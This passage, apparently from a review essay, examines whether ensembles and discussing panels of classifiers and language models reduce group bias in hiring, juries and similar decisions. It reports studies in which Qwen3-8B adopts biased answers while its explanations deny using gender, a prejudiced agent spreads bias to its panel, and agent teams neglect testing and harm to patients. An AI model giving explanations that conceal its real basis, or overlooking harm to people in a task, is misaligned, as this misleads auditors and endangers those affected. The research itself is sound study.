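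Drawing a classifier at random preserves equal acceptance rates. Suppose classifier *j* accepts a share *wⱼ* of women and *mⱼ* of men, and the program draws it with probability *pⱼ*. Women's overall acceptance rate is then *p₁w₁* + *p₂w₂* + … and men's is *p₁m₁* + *p₂m₂* + …. If *wⱼ* = *mⱼ* for every classifier, the two sums are equal. The same proof works for the share of qualified people who are accepted, since the numbers of qualified women and men do not depend on the draw.

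It fails for predictive value, the share of accepted people who are qualified. That share depends on how many people each classifier accepts, so a classifier that accepts more women has more weight in the women's average. In this invented example, 100 women and 100 men apply, and the program draws each classifier half the time.

| | Women accepted | Qualified among them | Men accepted | Qualified among them |
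|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 10 | 9 (90%) | 50 | 45 (90%) |
| Classifier B | 50 | 30 (60%) | 10 | 6 (60%) |
| Average under the draw | 30 | 19.5 (65%) | 30 | 25.5 (85%) |

Each classifier is equally reliable for both sexes. But most of the accepted women come through the less reliable one, so an accepted woman is less likely to be qualified than an accepted man.

A random draw can also equalize acceptance rates when each classifier favors one sex. In an example from Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, one classifier accepts two-thirds of women and no men, and another accepts one-third of men and no women. If the program draws the first with probability 1/3 and the second with probability 2/3, women's acceptance rate is 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9, and men's is 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9.

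The individual decisions are harder to defend. A man who draws the first classifier has no chance, however well qualified, while a woman who draws it has a two-in-three chance. Few people would call a courthouse impartial if one judge acquitted only women and another only men, even if the acquittal rates matched. The best defence of the draw is that neither sex has an advantage beforehand, and that people already accept some luck in which judge they get. That defence is more convincing when the deciders differ over, say, how much weight to give experience than when one accepts no men.

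Groups with equal acceptance rates can also differ in how evenly chances are spread among their members. Suppose two classifiers each accept half the men and half the women. They accept the same men but opposite halves of the women. If an even draw decides which classifier to use, every woman has a 50 percent chance, while half the men are certain to be accepted and the other half are certain to be rejected. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues suggest that the women's arrangement could be considered fairer because it spreads the chances evenly. This is persuasive if the women are equally deserving. If one classifier had picked out the qualified half, the draw would take places from qualified women.

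In another of their examples, the draw improves accuracy. A high score on a test indicates that a man is qualified but that a woman is not. A single cut-off accepts both sexes at the same rate only if it accepts everyone or no one, and it is then right half the time. Choosing at random between a classifier that is right about all women but rejects all men, and one that does the reverse, is right 75 percent of the time. Using the first classifier for women and the second for men would always be right, but it would mean openly applying different rules to the two sexes.

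### Why majority voting has no such guarantee

Most ensembles count votes or average scores instead of drawing lots. Suppose three classifiers each accept 50 out of 100 women and 50 out of 100 men. All three accept the same 50 women, so a majority vote accepts those 50 too, but they do not all accept the same men.

| Men | Classifier A | Classifier B | Classifier C | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
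| First 25 | Accept | Accept | Reject | Accept |
| Next 25 | Accept | Reject | Accept | Accept |
| Next 25 | Reject | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Last 25 | Reject | Reject | Reject | Reject |

The majority accepts 75 men, so three classifiers that each have no outcome gap together produce a gap of 25 points. An auditor who tested each classifier separately would find no gap. Where the members already share a bias, a majority vote can magnify it, as it did in the five-member panel described earlier.

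Averaging numerical estimates is safer than taking a majority vote. Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026), in *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, consider models that estimate what share of a social group votes for a party. If every model's estimate is within five percentage points of the truth, any weighted average of the estimates is too. They note that majority votes have no such guarantee.

They also show that repeated voting does little to correct a shared bias. They asked two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama-3.1-8B, to predict how thousands of American survey respondents had voted in three presidential elections, given a profile of each respondent. The models were right about roughly 85 percent of individuals, but their predicted vote shares for some groups were wrong by ten points or more. Asking the same model several times and taking the majority answer did not reduce these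 errors, because a majority vote cannot correct a mistake that the model makes every time. Removing a social category from the profiles reduced errors in some cases and increased them in others. Leaving out gender reduced the largest error for a gender group by 42 percent for Claude and 22 percent for Llama, but leaving out race increased the average error across groups by more than 40 percent.

### Ensembles measured group by group

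Even neural networks built in exactly the same way differ slightly, because training begins with random numbers and presents the examples in random order. A "deep ensemble" averages the predictions of several such networks. Ko, D'souza and colleagues (2023), in *FAIR-Ensemble*, found that averaging helped most where a single network did worst. On a standard test with 100 categories of images, an ensemble of 20 networks of one common design raised accuracy on the ten worst-recognised categories from 50.7 to 58.3 percent, and on the ten best from 92.4 to 93.5 percent. Average accuracy stopped improving much after four or five networks, but accuracy on the worst categories kept rising with up to 50 networks.

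They also tested the networks on photographs of celebrities, few of whom were blond men. The task was to tell blond from dark hair. Average accuracy rose from 92.0 to 94.0 percent, and accuracy for blond men rose from 9.4 to 21.8 percent. The gap narrowed, but the ensemble still misclassified nearly four in five blond men. By Condorcet's theorem, a majority vote of independent members who are each right only 9 percent of the time should be right even less often than a single member. Averaging may have avoided this because a few networks with high confidence can outweigh several with low confidence.

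In *The Disparate Benefits of Deep Ensembles*, Schweighofer, Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) tested ensembles of ten networks on 15 tasks with face photographs and chest X-rays. The ensembles were more accurate than their average member on every task, but they often widened the gaps between social groups. On one set of faces, accuracy in judging whether someone was at least 40 rose by 2.2 points. The outcome gap between men and women also grew by 2.2 points, and the gap in how often the networks correctly gave the positive answer grew by 1.7 points. Some other gaps shrank slightly, and the changes for X-rays were all below one point.

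Schweighofer and colleagues' explanation also accounts for much of what Ko found. Averaging can help only where members disagree, so the group whose cases cause more disagreement has more to gain. Schweighofer and colleagues tested this with an artificial task, telling T-shirts from shirts. Each example in one group showed two different pictures of the same type of garment, and each example in the other showed the same picture twice. Networks could learn to rely on different pictures in the first group, so they disagreed more there. Combining them improved performance on that group's cases and made no significant difference to the other's. In Ko's experiments, the networks disagreed most about the categories they recognised worst, so those categories gained most, but on some of Schweighofer and colleagues' tasks, the group that was already better off gained more.

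Giving individual networks different weights did not reliably reduce the gaps. Using a different cut-off for each group brought the ensemble's gaps down to those of an average member while keeping the gain in accuracy. But this method requires knowing each person's group and treating groups differently, which some definitions of fairness forbid. *Towards Understanding Fairness and its Composition in Ensemble Machine Learning* (2022) compared a wider range of ensemble methods and found that developers could build fair ensembles without such corrections if they chose the members and settings carefully.

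Combining a person's judgment with an algorithm's can also raise average accuracy while lowering accuracy for one group. Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, assume that the pair's error on each kind of case lies between the person's error and the algorithm's.

| Average error | Person alone | Algorithm alone | Person using the algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
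| First kind of case | 1.15 | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| Second kind of case | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| Overall | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

The pair makes fewer errors overall than either member alone, but more than the unaided person on the second kind of case. Donahue and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. If the algorithm were better on every kind of case, the pair could at best match it, so a pair that beats both must include cases where the person was better alone. The algorithm makes decisions on those cases worse unless the person knows to ignore it. If the two kinds of case belong to two social groups, the gap between the groups' error rates almost disappears in this example, but the second group gets more errors than it did from the unaided person.

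### Models that fail the same people

An ensemble needs members that make different mistakes. A job market also needs employers that make different mistakes, so that a good applicant rejected by one can still be hired by another. Researchers call it "algorithmic monoculture" when many deciders rely on the same or very similar algorithms. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) found signs of monoculture in several settings, and better individual models did little to reduce it. Ambiguous cases only partly explained the shared mistakes. For example, human dermatologists' mistakes only partly predicted which skin images the models would get wrong.

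*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often language models give the same wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. In a set of 71 models, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked at random. In a larger set of 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Some agreement is to be expected, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. But more accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

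In a hiring simulation, Kim and colleagues had 20 firms use language models to rank the same applicants for the same kind of job and interview the top quarter. If the firms' rankings had been unrelated, only 0.75²⁰, or 0.3 percent, of applicants would have received no interview. With models chosen at random, about 20 percent received none. Some of these applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, and the researchers did not compare social groups. They also found a benefit when all firms used the same model, an arrangement called monoculture. When each firm could hire only one person, those hired under monoculture got jobs they liked better, because several firms wanted the same people, who could then choose among them.

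The problem persists in newer models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked language models to judge which of two answers was better, and calculated the correlation between their errors (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they are identical). If *n* judges have an average correlation of *r*, their votes contain about as much information as those of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent judges. Ten judges based on five small models that anyone can download had a correlation of 0.21 and were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. A panel of GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4.

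The three strong judges were right 92 percent of the time on average, and their majority was right 93 percent of the time. On a second set of questions, about safety, they averaged 71 percent and their majority only 68 percent. A mixed panel of strong and weak judges contained more independent information, but on the first set it was slightly less accurate than the three strong judges. Hossain and colleagues found that the difficulty of the questions explained little of the correlation between the judges' errors. Mistakes in the answer key could still explain some of it, since good judges will all be marked wrong when the key is wrong.

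Even combining different types of program may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised decision models that grade work against a set of criteria. The two types tended to make the same mistakes, and the language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors.

### Do panels of language models reduce group bias?

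Du, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Bias Mitigation via Model Routing and Collaboration*, tested this directly with questions that do not contain enough information for an answer. In one, a grandson and his grandfather are trying to book a cab, and the model has to say who was uncomfortable using the phone. The right answer is that nobody can tell. For each question, another language model chose the most suitable panel from more than 50 open-weight models, and the panel voted without discussion. The bias score is the number of stereotyped answers minus the number that reverse the stereotype, divided by the total.

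| Models voting | Age | Gender | Disability | Race | Religion | Average of all eight categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| 7 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.18 |

Voting made little difference for age, where a single well-chosen model had a bias score of 0.25, although Du and colleagues describe voting as a stable improvement on a single model. Enlarging the panel from three to seven models did not reduce the average score, and the race score nearly doubled. One of the candidate models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, scored 0.06 for age and 0.00 for race on its own. Those scores may come from different questions, but they suggest that choosing one good model could work better than voting. Panels whose members saw one another's answers generally had lower bias scores than panels that only voted.

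Many recent language models share a bias in hiring that a vote among them would not remove. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 language models more than 24,000 pairs of job applications that were identical except for a typically Black or typically white name. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, recommended a phone interview for white applicants 2.1 percentage points more often. Of the 13 newer models, which came from eight developers, nine favoured Black applicants, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no significant gap.

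Gao and colleagues did not test panels, but averaging the gaps they report for individual models gives the gap that a random draw among those models would produce. A draw among Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o-mini, Gemma-4-31B, DeepSeek-V3.1 and GLM-5.1, which come from five companies, would favour Black applicants by about 0.9 points. Adding the older GPT-3.5-turbo would reduce this to 0.4 points, because its bias goes the other way. Using GPT-5.4-mini alone would reduce it to 0.1 points, not significantly different from zero, without deliberately including a biased model.

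A panel does help when its other members do not share the bias. Language models that screen résumés tend to prefer text written by an AI to text written by a person. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) added two small models with little of this preference to a larger one and took a majority vote. The measured bias fell from 82 to 30 percent for GPT-4o and from 79 to 23 percent for LLaMA-3.3-70B. The two small models could outvote the large one whenever they agreed, so the result is stronger evidence for adding models with little bias than for adding different models. The small models may also be worse at recognising a good applicant.

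The choice of members can change many decisions even when no social groups are involved. In Awuni, Achenie and colleagues' *Who Judges Matters* (2026), language models from four families favoured answers by models from their own family by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Changing which families were on the panel altered 18.5 percent of the results compared with a balanced panel. Members can also make different kinds of mistakes. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), ten models marked answers as correct or incorrect. They were right 96.5 percent of the time on average, but the share of errors that came from passing a wrong answer differed between models by as much as 56 percentage points. Two equally accurate panels could therefore treat borderline cases very differently.

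### What should "diverse" mean for a model?

In *Biased Programmers? Or Biased Data?* (2020), Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested whether programmers' race and gender affect the algorithms they write. About 400 AI engineers each wrote an algorithm to predict people's mathematical ability, and the researchers randomly varied the engineers' training data, incentives, and reminders or advice about bias. Biased predictions came mostly from biased data. The researchers found no evidence that women or engineers from minority groups wrote less biased algorithms. But engineers from the same demographic group tended to make similar errors, so averaging predictions across groups improved accuracy.

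Using language models from different developers does little to ensure that they make different mistakes. In Kim's data, two models from the same company chose the same wrong answer only 2 to 7 percentage points more often than comparable models from different companies. In Hossain's data, the errors of strong judge models were about as correlated across companies as within them. In the comparison with decision models, using a different method did not prevent shared mistakes either.

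Training models on different data or for different objectives looks more promising, because it can change what they learn to prefer. Cowgill's experiment supports this for data. For objectives, Gao and colleagues think that racial bias reversed after 2023 because developers changed how they adjust a model's behaviour after its initial training. But if so, most developers made similar changes, and their models ended up biased in the same direction.

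We should therefore define a diverse ensemble by how its members behave rather than by where they come from. Useful members make mistakes about different people within each social group, and they do not all favour the same group. An ensemble can have one property without the other, like the assessors in the earlier example who disagreed widely but all undervalued the woman's claim. Checking whether members make different mistakes requires cases with known answers, which are scarce in hiring and criminal justice. Checking which group they favour is easier, because researchers can submit pairs of applications that differ only in the name, as Gao did.

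## Groups of language models that discuss before deciding

Unlike the models in the ensembles above, language models can read one another's reasons and change their answers. In a typical set-up, a program runs several copies of one model, or several different models, each with its own instructions. Researchers call each copy or model an agent. The agents first answer a question alone. They then read the others' answers and reasons and may revise their own, often over several rounds, until they agree or the program counts their votes.

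Groups of language models that discuss before deciding are the closest available test of whether the effects of mixed juries carry over to algorithms, because the models can learn from each other and may answer differently depending on which other models are in the group.

Designers can make a group of language models diverse by assigning personas, for example by telling one agent that it is a lawyer and another that it is an elderly woman, or by building the agents on different models. Personas are easier to set up, but five copies of one model have all had the same training, whatever personas they are given. Many designers do neither, and in 53.6 percent of the set-ups that *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026) surveyed, the agents had no persona.

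### Simulated juries

No published experiment seems to give simulated jurors different races, let them deliberate, and compare how often they convict Black and white defendants. The nearest work varies the jurors' politics instead. Wu (2026), in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, collected 432,000 decisions from 20 models playing jurors of different ideologies, and found that ideology strongly affected how severely they judged a defendant. This supports the weak claim that different members decide differently. But a model told to judge like a conservative can only reproduce what it has learned about conservatives, which may not match how conservative jurors vote.

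Some simulations fix even more of the result in advance. *12 Angry AI Agents* (2026) gives twelve agents the personalities of the jurors in the film *12 Angry Men*, along with their prejudices, main arguments and opening vote of eleven to one. The researchers therefore wrote in the differences of opinion that a jury study is supposed to discover.

In October 2025 the law school of the University of North Carolina (UNC) staged a mock trial with three different language models as jurors. According to UNC's *AI jury finds teen not guilty* (2025), the defendant was a Black 17-year-old accused of helping with a robbery by standing behind the victim. ChatGPT leaned towards conviction, Claude favoured acquittal and Grok was "torn". After discussion all three voted to acquit, although a judge had convicted the defendant in the real case on which the trial was based. The trial shows that a model can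 change its vote during deliberation. To learn whether race or the mix of models mattered, the organisers would have needed to repeat the trial with a white defendant and with a jury of three copies of one model.

### Groups built from different models

In *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems*, Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025) measured gaps in error rates between men and women, with and without discussion among the models. They formed 20 groups, each with three different models from a pool of ten. Twelve groups predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, and eight predicted whether bank customers were a high credit risk. The models discussed each person for up to five rounds, in one of two formats. The table shows three of the groups that predicted income.

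| Members | Gap for each model alone (points) | Gap after discussion, in each format (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Mistral Nemo | 10.9, 10.8, 11.5 | 13.3, 13.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 | 9.5, 10.8, 10.9 | 9.2, 7.7 |
| GPT-4.1, Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4 | 10.9, 15.8, 8.0 | 8.0, 9.9 |

The first group ended up with a larger gap than any of its members, and the second with a smaller one. Madigan and colleagues conclude that nobody can predict a group's bias from its members' biases. That may be true, but these differences are small for a test on 488 people. If a third of them were women, as in the full dataset, changing three or four answers about women would move the gap by two points.

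Across all the groups, discussion typically reduced the accuracy gap by 3 percent for income and 8 percent for credit, so a gap of 10 points would become 9.7 or 9.2. But in the worst 5 percent of comparisons, the gap grew by at least 38 percent for income and 45 percent for credit. The result also depends on which errors are counted. The gap in how often the models said "yes" when that was the right answer typically fell by 80 percent, while the gap in how many of their "yes" answers were correct rose by 6 to 10 percent.

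Even the improvements are hard to attribute to diversity. The researchers told single models to answer without giving reasons but required agents in groups to explain themselves, and that difference alone could have changed the answers. They also did not test groups made up of copies of one model, which would have shown whether mixing models made any difference.

*Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm* (Li, Gao and Wang, 2026) compared groups of agents that all ran on the same model with a mixed group. The agents chose between three people who differed in age, race and gender, for example as candidates for an organ transplant, by giving each a probability. Each agent passed its choice and reasons on to later agents. By the last of four stages, inequality between the probabilities was 2.04 times the first agent's level when all the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, 1.20 times when they ran on DeepSeek-R1,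 and 1.44 times in the mixed group. The mixed group's intermediate result is what one would expect if a group's bias depends mostly on the average bias of its members.

The experiment probably exaggerates the problem, because the instructions told agents to consider age, race and gender. A lopsided choice in one case also may not produce an overall gap between groups, since the next case might go the other way. In a separate test with four DeepSeek-V3 agents, however, the final choices favoured younger people, women and Black people overall.

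Mixing models may do little partly because developers' later training makes models' demographic biases more alike, as *Monocultural Biases* (2026) found. Discussion can then remove some of the variety that remains. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) had models from five families propose ideas, and compared debate with a simple vote. Debate raised the quality score on one set of tasks from 79.2 to 85.6 but lowered the variety score from 3.41 to 3.29, and a second set showed the same pattern. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) found that mixed groups of small models were seldom more accurate than the best group built from a single model.

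### Agents with assigned identities

*The Social Cost of Intelligence* (Nguyen, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest test of identity diversity. Groups of four agents answered questions like the one about the grandfather and the cab, where the right answer is that nobody can tell. In some groups, the researchers told each agent to represent a social group that the question was about, such as the old or the young. In others, the agents represented unrelated social groups or had no identity. The researchers also told the agents to cooperate, debate or compete. The table shows the share of discussions with GPT-4.1-mini in which at least one agent ended on a stereotyped answer.

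| | Identities from the question | Other identities | No identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent alone | 13.6% | 8.3% | 6.9% |
| Four agents, cooperating | 15.7% | 9.6% | 6.9% |
| Four agents, debating | 22.4% | 12.0% | 7.2% |
| Four agents, competing | 73.3% | 28.2% | 13.5% |

Agents without an identity gave the fewest stereotyped answers in 26 of 27 comparisons, which covered three models, three sets of questions and three styles of discussion. Nguyen and colleagues also found that adding agents without an identity was the best defence they tried against an agent with deliberately biased instructions.

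The table is weaker evidence that discussion itself increases stereotyping, because four agents have four chances to give a stereotyped answer. If each did so 13.6 percent of the time, independently of the others, at least one would do so in 1 − 0.864⁴ = 44 percent of cases. The rates for cooperating and debating agents are well below that, so discussion may even have helped. Only the 73.3 percent rate for competing agents is too high to explain this way, and the instruction to compete may be responsible.

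The experiment also does not show that mixed groups are worse than uniform ones. Even a single agent with an identity did worse than one without, so much of the harm came from the persona rather than the mixture. Real jurors, unlike these agents, are not told to speak for their race. A Black juror on one of Sommers's juries was free to agree with the white jurors about everything, whereas an instruction to represent the elderly gives an agent a reason to treat age as relevant in every case.

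Personas also may not represent the people they stand for. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2025) compared the output of four models with answers from 3,200 people across 16 demographic identities. The models tended to describe groups in ways that did not match what their members said, and to make members seem more alike than they are. The researchers argue that these faults result from how developers train models, so newer models trained in the same way should have them too.

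Flattening matters for group composition because members of the same social group often disagree, as they did in the corporate-damages experiment. If every agent with the same persona gives much the same answer, a panel will look more divided by identity than a human one, and will leave out the person of colour who disagrees with most other people of colour. Adding more agents with that persona won't fix this, because they will repeat the same view.

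Professional personas are less likely to invite stereotypes about social groups, but they have not solved the problem either. When Li, Gao and Wang assigned their agents the roles of doctor, lawyer, engineer and merchant, the agents' choices still became more lopsided at each stage.

### Which agents give way

Whether a dissenting agent can improve a decision depends on how readily it abandons its answer and how readily the others listen. Asch's participants went along with a wrong majority about 32 percent of the time. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), the six models that could usually solve the tasks alone conformed only 10.4 percent of the time. But each of the twelve models tested tended to conform most on the hardest tasks. This is a concern for fairness because a shared leaning affects the outcome most in borderline cases.

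*Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) found that models were more likely to give up a right answer when the majority was wrong than to give up a wrong answer when the majority was right. Models also gave more weight to an answer endorsed by someone labelled an authority, whether or not the answer was right. *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that conformity improved accuracy when the early majority was right and produced confident errors when it was wrong.

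A group's composition affects whether agents change their answers, at least when the agents are given personas. In *From Single to Societal* (Li, Liu and Feng, 2025), pairs of agents with opposing answers discussed graduate-level science questions or disputed political and ethical claims. The researchers wrote the opening answers in advance, so only the personas varied. Agents were more likely to change their answer when the other agent's persona had the same race or gender as their own. This resembles Gaither's finding that white people conformed less in racially diverse groups.

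They also found an influence gap, but in the opposite direction to the one among human jurors. With GPT-4o, an agent with a white persona persuaded its partner 66.4 percent of the time, at least 9.9 percentage points less often than agents with any other racial persona. With Gemini 1.5 Pro, the male persona was the least persuasive of the five gender personas. A designer who assumed that agents with personas of colour would have less influence, as jurors of colour do, and gave them extra weight would have made this imbalance worse.

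The experiment does not explain these patterns. White mock jurors may have feared looking prejudiced, but there is no evidence that models have that motive. Their answers might reflect patterns in the text they learned from, or developers' efforts to remove bias. Whatever the cause, a designer can remove the cue. *When Identity Skews Debate* (2025) proposes hiding which agent wrote each answer, something a jury cannot do.

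Nobody seems to have directly tested whether language models show the effect that stood out in Sommers's experiment, where the makeup of the jury changed white jurors' votes before anybody had spoken. Researchers could easily do this by telling an agent who else is on its panel, varying the list, and recording its first answer before it reads any messages.

### How far one biased member spreads

A group will sometimes include a prejudiced member, whether by chance or through recruitment. In *Corrupting Ties*, Chataigner, Arzaghi and colleagues (2026) tested how such a member affects a group of five copies of one model. The agents predicted people's income, whether defendants would reoffend, or whether patients would return to hospital. In some runs the researchers replaced one agent's answer with "yes" for every man and "no" for every woman, along with an openly sexist reason. Afterwards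 that agent answered normally.

When all five agents could read each other's answers and then voted, replacing one, two or three of the answers with biased ones had little effect. Replacing four widened the gap in correctly recognised "yes" cases by up to 25 percentage points. In a chain, where each agent saw only the previous agent's answer and the last one decided, a single biased answer widened the gap by as much as 70 points for Qwen3-8B, the most easily influenced model. Most other models changed less, and one tended to move away from the biased answer.

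Nguyen and colleagues found that groups did better with fewer connections between agents, which seems to contradict this. But they counted a discussion as a failure if even one agent gave a stereotyped answer, whereas the connected groups in Chataigner's experiment could outvote such an agent. Connections may spread a stereotype to more agents while the majority still keeps it out of the decision.

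Chataigner and colleagues also read the reasons Qwen3-8B gave when it switched to the biased answer. It sometimes explicitly rejected gender as a reason but switched anyway. It now treated a woman's education or investment income as insufficient evidence of high earnings, although it had accepted the same evidence before switching. An auditor who read only the explanations could miss the bias.

A biased agent that stays for several rounds may do more lasting damage. Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems*, simulated hiring panels of four evaluators and instructed one to follow stereotypes. The panels scored 200 applications, each in 40 versions suggesting different genders and ethnicities, for a total of 8,000 résumés. The other evaluators' scores also became biased, and stayed biased after the researchers removed the instructed member. The researchers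 report that building panels from different models did not prevent such problems, because models from different families often had the same blind spots.

Both experiments deliberately introduced the bias, so they show how well groups resist a prejudiced member but not how often such a member would appear otherwise. Neither tested whether members with different leanings would balance each other.

### Equal hiring, unequal scrutiny

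A panel can also treat applicants differently during the hiring process even when it hires them at similar rates. In *Beyond Outcome Gaps*, Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded about 311,000 evaluations by simulated hiring committees. Three agents screened each applicant, and three others made the final decision about those who passed. All the agents in a committee used the same model but acted as gatekeepers, advocates or pragmatists. The researchers changed details such as name, nationality or career gaps while keeping the qualifications the same.

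Final hiring rates differed relatively little. But career gaps led agents to write suspicious private assessments and ask for sceptical checks, and identity cues led them to request investigations unequally. By the researchers' index, differences in the process were 2.7 to 4.7 times as large as differences in outcomes. That ratio depends on how they put very different measurements on one scale, so the overall pattern is more informative than the exact ratio.

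This is unfairness in how the group reached its decision, and Peter-Hagene's mixed juries did better in this respect than all-white ones. Zhao and colleagues changed the agents' instructions, for example by requiring job-related evidence before an agent could treat a career gap as a risk. The index of unfairness fell by 72 percent, while the overall hiring rate changed by less than two points. In Sommers's experiment, too, a few questions about racism affected first votes. Zhao and colleagues did not test whether a different mix of agents would also reduce this unfairness.

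### When no member takes responsibility

At least one well-known failing of human groups also occurs among agents. In the 1960s the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané studied diffusion of responsibility, people's tendency to do less in an emergency when others could also act. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, looked for the same behaviour by comparing a single agent with a team of one project manager and eight programmers. Every member of a team ran on the same Claude model.

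In one task, the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both goals, so the agents had to choose between them. With the three most capable models, the share of cases caught was 35 to 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for a single agent's. With two less capable models, the difference was only 1 to 5 points. In a second task, building a news recommender that avoids misinformation, the teams also did worse, by 3 to 17 points.

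Teams were less likely to test the finished program, to notice that it would harm patients, or to fix it if they noticed. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84 percent of the teams' disadvantage in the sepsis task, but for much less in the news task. Each programmer was told to complete one part of the program, and developers usually want models to stay within an assigned task, so the explanation need not involve anything like human indifference.

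Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. A group chat helped some models in the sepsis task. Naming one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, worked better. The most reliable remedy combined a safety lead with written safety requirements from the project manager.

Srinivasan and colleagues measured how members' duties affected safety, so their study does not test whether changing who the members are makes decisions fairer between social groups. Their result is still relevant to panels that make decisions about people, where each agent may check only its own part of an application, leaving no agent to compare how the panel treats men and women. A designer could give one agent that job and the power to reopen decisions, but no one has tested whether this would narrow a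 gap in outcomes or error rates.
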